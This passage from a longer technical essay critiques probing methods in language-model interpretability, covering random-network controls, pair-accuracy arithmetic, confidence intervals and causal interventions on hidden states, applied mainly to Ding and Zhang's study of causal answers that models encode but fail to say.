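*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment from 2009, in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The test repeats the whole probing procedure on B networks with random weights and calculates

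p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 0.0099. The paper applied the test to BERT, an earlier language model. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

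The formula also applies to other controls. Ding and Zhang report p = 0 for their control task because none of the 20 random assignments matched the real probe. Under the formula, the lowest possible p-value with 20 assignments is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Failing this test doesn't mean that a layer lacks the information. According to the same paper, much of the information about parts of speech is already linearly available in the input vectors. The difference between the trained and the untrained network measures what training added. In a third experiment, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in the small model Pythia-160m. The input vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced it to 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the score was therefore available before the first layer, although a comparison with guessing would make nearly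 all of it seem to come from the model's layers.

The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Another language model then tries to describe what each direction responds to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In many settings, the descriptions of directions from the randomised models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

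They also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random input vector, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the random models' scores depended on each word having the same input vector every time it appeared. A different measure did separate trained from random models. In trained models, directions from later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

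Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They held parts of it at or near random values while the rest learned. These partly random autoencoders are the counterpart of Ding and Zhang's random directions, and here they nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when used for probing.

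Methods that intervene in a network can fail in the same way. One of them inserts part of a hidden state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let arbitrarily complex functions define which part of the state corresponds to which step of the algorithm. Language models with random weights then matched the algorithm in 100% of cases on a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence. The paper also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm this way. The problem doesn't arise if the functions have to be linear, which is a good reason to keep probes linear too.

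Ding and Zhang tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, and its probe score was again 0.994. But that model had been trained on large amounts of text, so it can't serve as an untrained control. Running the same probe on a Qwen2.5 model with random weights would take little compute. A score near 0.99 would mean that the architecture alone makes the label readable, most likely through the order of the names. A score near 0.5 would show that the signal depends on training, though a trained model could still have learned to track word order rather than the answer.

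## Why all three are needed together, and how to score them

### Invented readouts on four pairs

Without any one of the three criteria, a readout that the full definition rejects would pass. Four invented counterfactual pairs illustrate this. Each prompt contains a question of the form "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" and one sentence of evidence that uses either "causes" or "prevents". In the original prompts, the evidence agrees with everyday knowledge: smoking causes lung cancer, watering prevents wilting, rain causes floods, and sunscreen prevents sunburn. The edited prompts swap the verb, which reverses the correct answer.

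Each cell shows a readout's answer to the original prompt, then its answer to the edited one. The last two columns show how many pairs the readout and its control, respectively, get right on both prompts. Coin flips would get one pair in four right on average.

| Readout | Smoking | Watering | Rain | Sunscreen | Pairs right | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answers* | Yes, No | No, Yes | Yes, No | No, Yes | | |
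| Everyday knowledge | Yes, Yes | No, No | Yes, Yes | No, No | 0 | 1 |
| Flipped sign | No, Yes | Yes, No | No, Yes | Yes, No | 0 | 1 |
| Arbitrary direction | Yes, No | No, Yes | Yes, No | No, Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Verb in the evidence | Yes, No | No, Yes | Yes, No | No, Yes | 4 | 1 |

The everyday-knowledge readout recovers all four original answers, so it would score perfectly on a test set of familiar questions. Only the edited prompts show that it does not use the evidence.

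The readout with the flipped sign changes its answer within every pair, but always in the wrong direction. Scoring reversal as any change of answer would count this as a success. Ding and Zhang's stricter wording requires the correct answer on the edited prompt. Recovery is still needed, because a readout that always contradicts everyday knowledge would be right on all four edited prompts and on none of the originals.

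Outputs also change in the wrong direction outside invented tables. Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026), in *From Association to Decision Value*, gave simulated robot controllers the same camera view with two goals that required opposite turns, and measured how often the first move changed. If a controller can only turn left or right, this switch rate is the share of views where both moves are correct plus the share where both are wrong. These controllers could also halt, so the switch rate only roughly matched that sum. After 50 training episodes, they were correct for both goals in 38.9% of views and wrong for both in 7.4%. The researchers wanted to predict how well other robot models would do after training on each controller's data. In an exploratory analysis, either share alone improved the predictions more than the switch rate did.

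The arbitrary direction gets every prompt right, but so does its control. The test has only eight prompts, so a readout that guesses by coin flip has a 1 in 256 chance of getting them all right. Out of 1,000 such readouts, about four would pass every check here.

The last readout answers Yes whenever the evidence contains "causes". It meets all three criteria, and no score on these eight prompts can distinguish it from a readout that follows the evidence. A ninth prompt with the evidence "Lung cancer causes smoking" could distinguish them, because the correct answer to the smoking question would be No, but this readout would still answer Yes.

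*PAIR* (2026) describes a real probe with this kind of fault. The probe was meant to judge from hidden states whether each step of an AI agent's work was correct. It was tested on histories that already contained an error. Some of the next steps continued the error fluently, while others contradicted the history and were correct. The probe tracked whether a step fitted the earlier text rather than whether it was correct.

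*ChainCheck* (2026) puts a number on a related fault, in scores that are meant to show whether a text contains enough evidence for a conclusion. It uses three versions of each text: A is untouched, B has an edit that leaves the chain of evidence intact, and D has an edit that breaks it. AUC(X > Y) is the share of texts for which version X scores higher than version Y, with ties counting half. Then

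chain effect = AUC(B > D) − 0.5

edit effect = AUC(A > B) − 0.5

Σ = chain effect − |edit effect|

Suppose a score depends only on whether someone has edited the text. It separates A from D perfectly, so the usual measure, AUC(A > D), is 1.00. But B and D tie, so the chain effect is 0, the edit effect is 0.5 and Σ is −0.5. A score that depends only on the evidence also has an AUC(A > D) of 1.00, but its Σ is +0.5.

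### From prompt accuracy to pair accuracy

Passing both recovery and reversal means being right on both prompts of a pair. Researchers usually report the average accuracy a over all prompts, which doesn't fix the share r of pairs that are right on both. With n pairs there are 2n(1 − a) errors. If each error falls in a different pair, they spoil 2n(1 − a) pairs, and if they always fall two to a pair, they spoil n(1 − a). Dividing by n gives

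2a − 1 ≤ r ≤ a

| Average accuracy a | Lowest possible r | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Separate accuracies for original and edited prompts, a₁ and a₂, narrow the range of possible values for r. The lower bound is still a₁ + a₂ − 1 (or 0, if that is negative), but r can't exceed the smaller of the two accuracies. For example, if an average of 0.75 comes from accuracies of 0.95 and 0.55, r must be between 0.50 and 0.55.

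Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prove that every value within these bounds is possible. Their pairs ask one question in two wordings, so the correct answer doesn't change, but the same arithmetic applies. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% accuracy on questions about who was in front of whom in descriptions of 1,024 people standing in line. It got both wordings right in only 56.8% of pairs. With that average, the share could have been anywhere from 46.2% to 73.1%.

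Pair scoring has a longer history in tests of common sense. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence with "small". The model has to decide what "it" refers to, and changing the word reverses the answer. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave a point only when a model solved both sentences. The score of RoBERTa-large, an earlier language model, fell from 89.71% to 79.41%, practically the lower bound of 2 × 89.71 − 100 = 79.42. This means the model almost never got both sentences in a pair wrong. When it got only one wrong, it had given the same answer to both, so nearly all of its failures were failures to reverse.

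Elazar and colleagues also deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa-large still solved 40.35% of these nonsensical pairs. They warn that pair scoring can't remove a cue that gives away the answer in both sentences. The verb readout succeeds by using such a cue.

How much the reversal test adds depends on the prompts in the recovery test. Ding and Zhang's probe scores already seem to combine the two tests, so a separate reversal score could add little. But if the test set contains only familiar originals, a probe can have an accuracy of 1.00 and any pair accuracy from 0 to 1.

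Counting every possible outcome is more useful than reporting any single average. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) uses A for the correct answer to the original question and B for the correct answer to the edited one, then records the readout's two answers in order. AB means both answers were right, AA means the readout gave the original answer both times, BB means it gave the edited answer both times, and BA means both answers were wrong. In the invented table, everyday knowledge produces AA on every pair and the flipped sign produces BA. For yes/no questions, AB / (AB + AA) is the share of pairs that reversed, among those where the readout got the original answer right.

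### Chance for a pair

Two independent coin flips are both right a quarter of the time, but 0.25 is not the chance level for every uninformed readout. Let d be the probability that such a readout gives different answers to the two prompts. It has no information about which prompt is which, so half of these pairs come out right and half wrong. A pair that gets the same answer twice is never fully right. Chance is therefore

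r = d / 2

This gives 0.25 for a guesser that flips a coin independently for each answer (d = 0.5), 0.5 for one whose two answers are always opposite (d = 1), and 0 for one whose two answers are always the same (d = 0). All three have a prompt accuracy of 0.5.

A linear readout gives opposite answers to the two members of a pair whenever the edit moves its weighted sum across the decision boundary, in either direction. Ding and Zhang build their sham control from the differences between paired hidden states, which favours directions where the edit changes this sum a lot. The sham control's chance level for pairs could therefore be well above 0.25.

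Sion discovered the problem while preparing the experiment on unchosen paths. The original rule counted a pair as a success if the probe was right on both prompts, and compared the success rate with 0.25. Sion simulated a guesser that always gave opposite answers to the two prompts but had no information about the correct order. It got half the pairs right, and the test gave a false positive in 100% of the simulated datasets.

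Before collecting the new data, Sion replaced pair accuracy with prompt accuracy and compared it with 0.5. This works because, if w is the share of pairs that are wrong on both prompts, a little algebra gives

a = 1/2 + (r − w) / 2

Average accuracy exceeds 0.5 only if more pairs are fully right than fully wrong, and an uninformed guesser is equally likely to get a pair fully right or fully wrong.

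Sion also changed the significance test, because the networks came in families of related variants whose results weren't independent. The new test took each family's average accuracy, subtracted 0.5, and randomly flipped the signs of these differences many times. Without a real signal, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the flipped versions show how high the overall average can get by chance. For example, if there were five families and all scored above 0.5, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns would give an average that high, so p would be 0.03. In simulations without a signal, the new test gave false alarms in 2.5% of datasets with independent guesses and 2.2% with opposite ones, close to the intended 2.5%. On the real data, the score of 0.521 had a p-value of 0.18.

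*TimeLitmus* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how events affect time series, compares pair accuracy with the product of the two prompt accuracies. If those accuracies are 0.9 and 0.8, independent errors would give a pair accuracy of 0.72. A lower pair accuracy means that the errors are spread over more pairs than independence predicts. The product isn't a chance level, though. For a random guesser that always gives the two prompts opposite answers, the product is 0.25, but the pair accuracy is 0.5.

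Linked scores also shift chance in larger groups. Each of the 400 items in Winoground, a test of image captioning, has two images and two captions, and the model scores all four pairings. The strictest measure requires both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives its chance level as 1/6, because four random scores have six equally likely top twos. The measure combines two simpler ones, each with a chance level of 1/4, but multiplying those levels would wrongly give 1/16.

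### Sampling error

For 80 independent questions and an accuracy of 0.5, the standard error is 0.056, so a 95% interval is ±0.11 (1.96 standard errors). Ding and Zhang give the same figure and treat changes of less than about ten percentage points as unresolved. Their gap of about 0.5 between probe and spoken answer is far too large to be sampling error.

Showing that a control is at chance is much harder with only 80 questions. The margin of error is ±0.11, so a control that scores 0.50 could have a true accuracy of 0.60, or the reverse. Halving the margin to ±0.055 takes 320 questions.

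The usual standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 1, and it gives a perfect score an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For a perfect score on N questions, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is N / (N + 3.84), which is 0.95 for 80 questions and 0.86 for the 24 questions in one of Ding and Zhang's hard-negative families.

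The two prompts in a pair share a story, so their errors may not be independent, and it is safer to score by pair. If the weakest model got 75 of 80 pairs right, the Wilson interval for its pair accuracy runs from 0.86 to 0.97. For the 72-billion-parameter model's perfect score, Ding and Zhang report an interval of 0.99 to 1.00, which they estimated from the interval widths of smaller models. The Wilson interval for that score would start at 0.98 for 160 independent prompts and at 0.95 for 80 pairs.

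### A reporting checklist, applied to the study

One checklist item needs its own result because it concerns edits that should not change the readout. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline for counterfactual edits, since language models also react to rewording that preserves meaning.

Ding and Zhang ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16. They put the 80 anti-commonsense questions into five wordings, including a passive and a Chinese version, and fitted a separate probe for each. In cross-validation within one wording, the probes scored 0.963 to 1.000. On the other wordings, they averaged 0.672, ranging from 0.450 to 0.956. The probe fitted on passive sentences scored 0.500 on the original ones. Probes can recover the answer in every wording, but each probe partly depends on the wording it was fitted on. This counts against Ding and Zhang's claim that reversal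 proves the readout tracks the causal direction and not the wording.

| What a claim of "encodes" should report | Ding and Zhang's study | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model, layer, token position, type of probe and questions | All stated, but with two accounts of the layer choice | Partly met |
| **Recovery** on held-out prompts, with pairs kept together | 0.969 to 1.000 | Met |
| **Reversal** as the share of pairs right on both prompts | No pair score; the averages imply at least 0.94 | Partly met |
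| Scores under edits that leave the answer unchanged | Average of 0.672 across wordings | Partly met |
| **Random-direction control** on both tests, with its expected score | 0.548 to 0.659 on prompts; no pair score or expected score | Partly met |
| **Sham control** on both tests, with its expected score | No readout score | Not reported |
| Score of a readout that uses only the likeliest shortcut | None for the order of the names | Not reported |
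| Intervals suited to small samples, with pairs as units | Resampling by item; estimated widths for two models | Partly met |

The rows in bold are the criteria in the definition. The study meets the recovery criterion. It very probably meets the reversal criterion in the literal sense, although the edit also changes the format of the question. It doesn't establish that both controls are at chance, so it doesn't meet its own definition for any of the nine models.

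Much of the missing evidence should take little work to produce. Ding and Zhang's public release includes hidden states and the probe's output for each item, so anyone could count the fully correct pairs. Fitting a readout to the stored states of the nonsense-word questions would give the sham score. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter models would need new runs for the pair count, because the researchers didn't keep a record of which items those probes got right.

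## Encoded is not the same as used

A hidden state could meet all three criteria without influencing the model's answer, just as the classifier in Su and Zhang's example did not use a number that a probe could read. Ding and Zhang go further than their definition in one section heading, where they claim that the internal direction "is used". To support this, they edited hidden states while Qwen2.5-7B was running and measured how its output changed.

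### Three ways to edit a hidden state

An intervention of this kind interrupts an ordinary run of the model after a chosen layer. The researcher edits the state at one token position, and the remaining layers continue from the edited version. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let α = v · h be the state's value along it. The usual edits are:

- **Erasing the direction** sets the value to zero: h ← h − αv
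- **Changing the value** replaces α with a target α*: h ← h + (α* − α)v
- **Replacing the whole state** inserts the state from another prompt, the donor: h ← h(donor)

As an invented example, suppose a state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), so the value along v is 2. The target value is −1, and the donor state, (−2, 0.25), also has the value −1 along v. The last column gives the value along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v.

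| Edit | New state | Value along v | Value at right angles to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Erase v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Change the value to −1 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 1 |
| Replace the whole state | (−2, 0.25) | −1 | −1.75 |

If erasing v changes the output, the model depended on something along v. Changing the value along v is a more demanding test, because the output should move towards an answer the researcher can predict. Replacing the whole state shows whether anything at that position and layer matters. If the output still doesn't change, the later layers aren't using the information at that point, however well a probe reads it.

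### Erasing the direction along which pairs differ most

Ding and Zhang took the main direction of the differences between paired commonsense states and erased it at layer 27, which they elsewhere describe as the model's last transformer block. They used 30 pairs of prompts. Each prompt gives a probability for every possible next token, so a pair gives two distributions, p and q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

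D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. The table lists how the average divergence changed after each edit. LEACE removes the information about a label that a linear classifier could use.

| What the edit removed | Change in divergence between paired outputs |
|---|---|
| Main direction of the commonsense pairs | −96.3% |
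| Main direction of the nonsense-word pairs | −31.7% |
| A random direction | +0.7% |
| Linearly readable label information (LEACE) | −21.6% |

Ding and Zhang's experiment shows that removing this direction makes the model's outputs for the two prompts almost the same. They conclude that the direction takes part in the model's "internal comparison" of the prompts, but the model processes each prompt in a separate run and never compares them.

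The choice of direction makes that result likely. Singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the paired states differ most, so erasing it brings the states closer together than erasing any other single direction. This holds exactly for the pairs used to find the direction, and Ding and Zhang don't report keeping the 30 test pairs separate. After the last block, only a rescaling step and the output layer remain, so more similar states will usually produce more similar outputs. A random direction is a weak comparison because erasing one from a state of d numbers removes on average only 1/d of the squared difference, which is less than 0.1% when d is in the thousands.

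The direction in which paired states differ most need not be the one that carries the answer. Suppose the two states in each pair differ by 1.0 in a number that depends on word order and by 0.1 in a number that depends on the answer. The second difference is positive in half of the pairs and negative in the rest, depending on which prompt has the answer Yes. The output score is the sum of the two numbers. The main direction is then the word-order number, and erasing it reduces the difference in scores from about 1.0 to 0.1. For small differences, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in scores, so it falls by 99% even though the signal for the answer is intact. By the same rule, the reported 96.3% fall in divergence corresponds to a fall of about 81% in the difference in scores.

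The LEACE result suggests the same. If LEACE worked as intended, a linear probe could no longer recover the label, yet 78% of the divergence between the outputs remained. Most of the divergence would then come from something other than the label information that a linear probe reads. Erasing the main direction removes all variation along it, including any unrelated to the label. This interpretation is tentative because Ding and Zhang give few details of how they fitted LEACE, but their main comparison method gives weaker support than they suggest for the claim that the model uses the decoded answer.

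The study also doesn't report whether the erasure made the answers worse. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 53.7% of the commonsense questions correctly, so there was little accuracy to lose. A more informative experiment would use questions that the model answers with high accuracy, erase the direction, and count the new errors. As a control, it would separately erase a direction that accounts for as much of the difference between paired states but not for the answer.

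### Changing the value along the direction

Ding and Zhang write in their main text that they replaced a prompt's value with that of its reversed partner, but according to their appendix, they inserted group averages instead. The averages were 26.25 for commonsense prompts and 24.09 for anti-commonsense prompts, only about half a standard deviation apart.

| Edit to the 80 anti-commonsense prompts | Accuracy | Share of Yes answers |
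|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.675 |
| Commonsense average (26.25) | 0.512 | 0.688 |
| Two standard deviations higher (33.83) | 0.487 | 0.713 |
| Change along the nonsense-word direction | 0.512 | 0.688 |
| Change along a random direction | 0.500 | 0.675 |

A change of 0.0125 corresponds to one question, so no edit changed the number of correct answers by more than one. Ding and Zhang call this a null result with limited power.

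A more basic weakness of the test is that it inserts the average for a different type of question, although the direction separates a question from its reversed partner. Moving a prompt from the anti-commonsense average to the commonsense average gives no reason to expect the opposite answer. Inserting the partner's value would give one, but the appendix doesn't report the average for partners, so even the larger step to 33.83 may have been too small or in the wrong direction. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the value can control the answer.

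### Replacing the whole state

For the third test, Ding and Zhang took 42 anti-commonsense questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and 41 commonsense questions that it had answered correctly. They paired each wrongly answered question with a correctly answered one, the donor. In 40 of the pairs, both questions had the same type of causal diagram. They then replaced the wrongly answered question's state at the last token, after the last block, with the donor's.

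| Inserted state | Correct answers out of 42 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own state | 0 | 0.000 |
| Own state plus the average difference from the donors | 8 | 0.190 |
| State from another, randomly chosen question | 13 | 0.310 |
| State from the paired donor | 24 | 0.571 |

They interpret the last row as evidence that the donor's state is causally sufficient to correct more than half of the wrong answers. But the model produces its answer from this state. If the edit overwrites the output of the last block, as the description suggests, nothing from the original question can reach the output layer. The model then gives the donor's answer, which counts as a correction whenever it also happens to be right for the original question.

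On this account, the 57.1% is the share of pairs in which both questions have the same correct answer. Two unrelated yes/no questions with balanced answers agree half the time, and the reported 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.71 includes 0.5. The lower score for random donors, 31.0%, can be explained by the model's tendency to answer Yes. In the main experiment, the model answered Yes to 70% of the 80 questions and got 40 of the 80 right, so 29 of its 40 errors were a wrong Yes. A state taken from another question will usually produce Yes again, which is wrong for most of the questions the model missed. That state is intact, although Ding and Zhang attribute the 31.0% to scrambling of the state.

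Comparing each new answer with the donor's own answer would settle the matter. If they match in all 42 cases, the experiment shows only that the output layer reads the final state, which is true of every model of this design. The result would mean more if the edit overwrote the input to the last block, because attention could then bring in information from the original question.

All three experiments concern the end of the network, but the main probe for Qwen2.5-7B reads layer 8. Ding and Zhang don't test whether later layers use what the probe finds there.

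### A country that the model uses at one position but not at another

Merin ran such a test at earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require two steps of recall. After three worked examples, the prompt read "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". If X is Lyon, the model has to recall that Lyon is in France and that the capital of France is Paris, and the text never mentions France.

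A simple readout compared each state with the average state for every country and chose the closest. At the last token of the prompt, it identified the country with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the whole state at this position with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer at any tested layer up to layer 20. The same replacement at the last token of the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts.

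Merin then replaced only the part of the state that distinguishes countries. The average states of 25 countries differ along 24 directions. A state may also carry a copy of the city's name, which would give away the country, so the edit left out whatever those directions shared with the name's input vectors. The results for 1,038 cities that the model knew were:

| Replaced part of the state | Answer changes, city's last token | Answer changes, prompt's last token |
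|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Country directions only | 79% | 0% |
| City-name directions only | 0% | not reported |

Swapping states between two cities in the same country left the answer unchanged, as it should. The edit therefore changes the answer only where the model uses the country, even though a readout is almost perfect where the model doesn't use it. Later layers probably get the information from the city's token through attention, so editing the copy at the end of the prompt makes no difference.

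Ding and Zhang also measure at the last prompt token, and layer 8 is well before layer 20. Causal questions may work differently from questions about capitals, so this doesn't prove that the model fails to use what their probe recovers. But it shows that a probe can recover information almost perfectly at that position, in a model of the same family and size, even when the model doesn't use it.

Negative results from such edits also need careful interpretation. Merin counts a value as used only if replacing it changes the output at least 10 percentage points more often than replacing random directions does, with a confidence interval above zero. It counts a value as unused only if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Any other result is unresolved. The test is valid only if replacing the whole state has an effect somewhere. A null result with a margin of ±11 points, such as the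 one for the value change, would be unresolved by this standard.

A positive result can also mislead when the edited directions overlap with something else the model uses. In another of Merin's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had to work out b from an equation such as "b = 3 + 2" and write it a few tokens later. At the end of the equation, replacing the directions associated with b changed the written value in 30% of pairs. This does not show that the model had already computed b, because the token at this position is one of the two numbers in the sum. When Merin removed the directions for that copied digit, the effect fell to 2%, whereas replacing the digit's directions alone changed the written value in 96% of pairs. The direction in the causal study may overlap with word order in the same way, and none of the study's controls removes that overlap.

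### Amnesic probing and the parts of a probe's direction

In 2021, Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has identified and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe's accuracy turned out not to be a reliable guide to how important a property is for the task. They also cite later work by Canby and colleagues, which requires the removal to be complete, leaving nothing of the property, and selective, leaving unrelated information unchanged. Erasing the main direction of the paired differences isn't selective if that direction also carries word order.

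Tiwari and colleagues examined the parts of a single probe's direction. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had to answer True or False to simple factual statements after an instruction to answer incorrectly. The probe was the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues had proposed, and at layer 20 it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder supplied 16,384 features, each with a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ. The probe's output then splits into contributions from the individual features:

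w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the model's preference for True over False. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though that is more than the two to three expected by chance. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time.

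| Removed features | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

With 54 features that ranked high in both lists, the share of changed answers rose to 27%. With 54 features that ranked high only for the probe, the share was 6%. The features with the largest weights in a probe can therefore be mostly irrelevant to the answer.

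The paper's title is more general than this result. Erasing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so this decodable direction does influence the model. The set of features in the fourth row, which the researchers chose from the probe's output without looking at the model's answers, had almost as large an effect. They took into account how strongly each feature is active, whereas the alignment ranking puts features that are almost never active near the top. Much of the gap between the probe and the model's behaviour comes from ranking features by alignment.

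Removing the 16 features in the first row also changed answers mostly in one direction. In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only four from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues regard this consistent direction as a sign of causal influence, since the removed features had been supplying evidence for True. This is reasonable, but a model could shift towards False in general and still distinguish true statements from false ones.

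### Whether use belongs in the definition

Harding distinguishes the two in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which proposes three conditions under which a model's hidden states represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and a state can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough for the first condition. For the second, there must be an edit to the hidden states that makes the property harder for every plausible probe to read while leaving probes for other properties nearly unaffected, and the model's output must then get worse "in an expected way".

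In an example from the paper, a model assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children". If it uses the information that the subject is singular, erasing that information should bring the two probabilities close to 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" could also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses that information.

The erasure experiment on causal questions doesn't meet this condition. It doesn't check whether other properties, such as the order of the names, stay readable, and it measures how similar two outputs are instead of how good they are. Harding also notes that it is unclear how much worse an output should get when the model was already failing before the edit. This applies to every question where the probe is right and the spoken answer is wrong.

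Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Their main justification is that representations are supposed to explain behaviour. If someone says that a model answered No because it represented smoking as harmful, the explanation fails unless that representation contributed to the answer.

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels, which can serve different purposes: states that carry information, states whose information is useful or in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Linear decoding belongs to the second level. It supports explanations of how a system could possibly do something, while explaining how it actually does it requires evidence of use. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because requiring current use has a drawback too. It excludes information that may become useful later, such as a foreign sentence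 that someone has memorised by sound but can't understand until they learn the language.

At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster on how they thought about representations and what they claimed in print. Some thought of representations as information that is used but published claims about information that is usable, and none did the reverse. A reader may well take "encodes" to mean that the information is used, as the author does, even when the evidence shows only that it is usable.

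Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish six levels of claims about a feature. The second is that a stated kind of decoder can read the feature, and the fifth is that the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. They caution that a claim at one level doesn't necessarily imply those below it. A later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately, so use doesn't necessarily imply decodability.

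There is a good reason that the definition of encoding Ding and Zhang adopted doesn't require the model to use the encoded information. Their central claim is that a state can encode the correct answer while the model outputs the wrong one. If encoding required the state's answer to determine the output, this would be impossible by definition, and their two kinds of failure would become one. Requiring the model to use the information on other questions of the same kind would preserve the distinction, but it would need evidence that the study doesn't provide.

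A definition of encoding that doesn't require the model to use the information is legitimate, as long as the claims based on it don't go beyond what it supports. The paper sometimes goes further. It says "the hidden state knows" when describing the tongue-tie case, and its heading about use overstates what its three interventions show.

### States that encode a wrong answer

The definition also doesn't distinguish a state that contains a wrong answer from one that contains no information about the question. Recovery requires the probe's prediction to match the correct answer, so a state can only encode correct answers. Suppose a model misreads the counterfactual premise "smoking prevents lung cancer" as "smoking causes lung cancer" but makes no other mistake. Asked whether smoking prevents lung cancer, it answers No, and a normally reliable probe also predicts No from its hidden state. Under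 the premise, the correct answer is Yes, so by the definition this state doesn't encode the answer. The two-by-two table counts it as "no signal found", just as it would a state with no information about the question.

Han and colleagues trained probes on a model's final choices, and those probes usually detected such mistakes. The restriction therefore comes from the choice of label rather than from a limit of probing.

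Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose a definition that allows for wrong content without requiring use. Let π be a readout that turns a hidden state into an answer. A state h represents the answer s if

π(h) = s

and it misrepresents the input if s differs from the true answer. To exclude readouts that always return the same thing, they require that π be right for at least two inputs whose true answers differ. In their example, a person sees a rope and reports a snake. The brain state then represents a snake, because that is what the report returns, and it is a misrepresentation because the object is a rope.

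Under this definition, for about half of the causal questions, the state represents the correct answer if the readout π is the probe and the wrong one if π is the model's output layer. DeepSeek-7B's output layer doesn't qualify under the definition on these questions, since it answered Yes to all 80. Onoo and colleagues allow any readout, so their definition can't determine which answer is the state's real content.

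We can decide by looking at use, because the relevant readout is then the one the later layers perform. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses, who reaches to the left of an object that is on the right. The visual system still contains as much information about the object's position as before, but the rest of the system turns that information into the wrong movement. They call this misuse. In their terms, the "Causal Tongue-Tie" would be misuse if the probe has found the answer itself and not a cue such as word order. The model that misread "prevents" would be a case of misrepresentation.

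Harding describes testing for misrepresentation by editing the state so that plausible probes read the true value, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the output improves. For example, the language model BERT might reject the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because one of its states marks "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting that state should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

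For the wrong answers in the causal study, this test has almost nothing to correct, because the probe already recovers the right answer from nearly every state. In Harding's account, a probe matters because it stands in for how later layers might read the state. If the probe decodes Yes but those layers produce No, it may be a poor stand-in. The later layers might read the causal answer in another form, or not at all.

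The definition could allow a state to encode a wrong answer if it required correctness of the probe overall and not of each state. Researchers would first show that a probe meets the three criteria across a large set of pairs, then count whatever it predicts for a new state as the answer encoded there, right or wrong. But the predictions alone would not distinguish a mistake by the probe from a mistake in the state. Qwen2.5-0.5B's probe made five errors on 160 prompts, and only an intervention such as Harding's could show which kind they were.

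## From encoding an answer to saying it and understanding it

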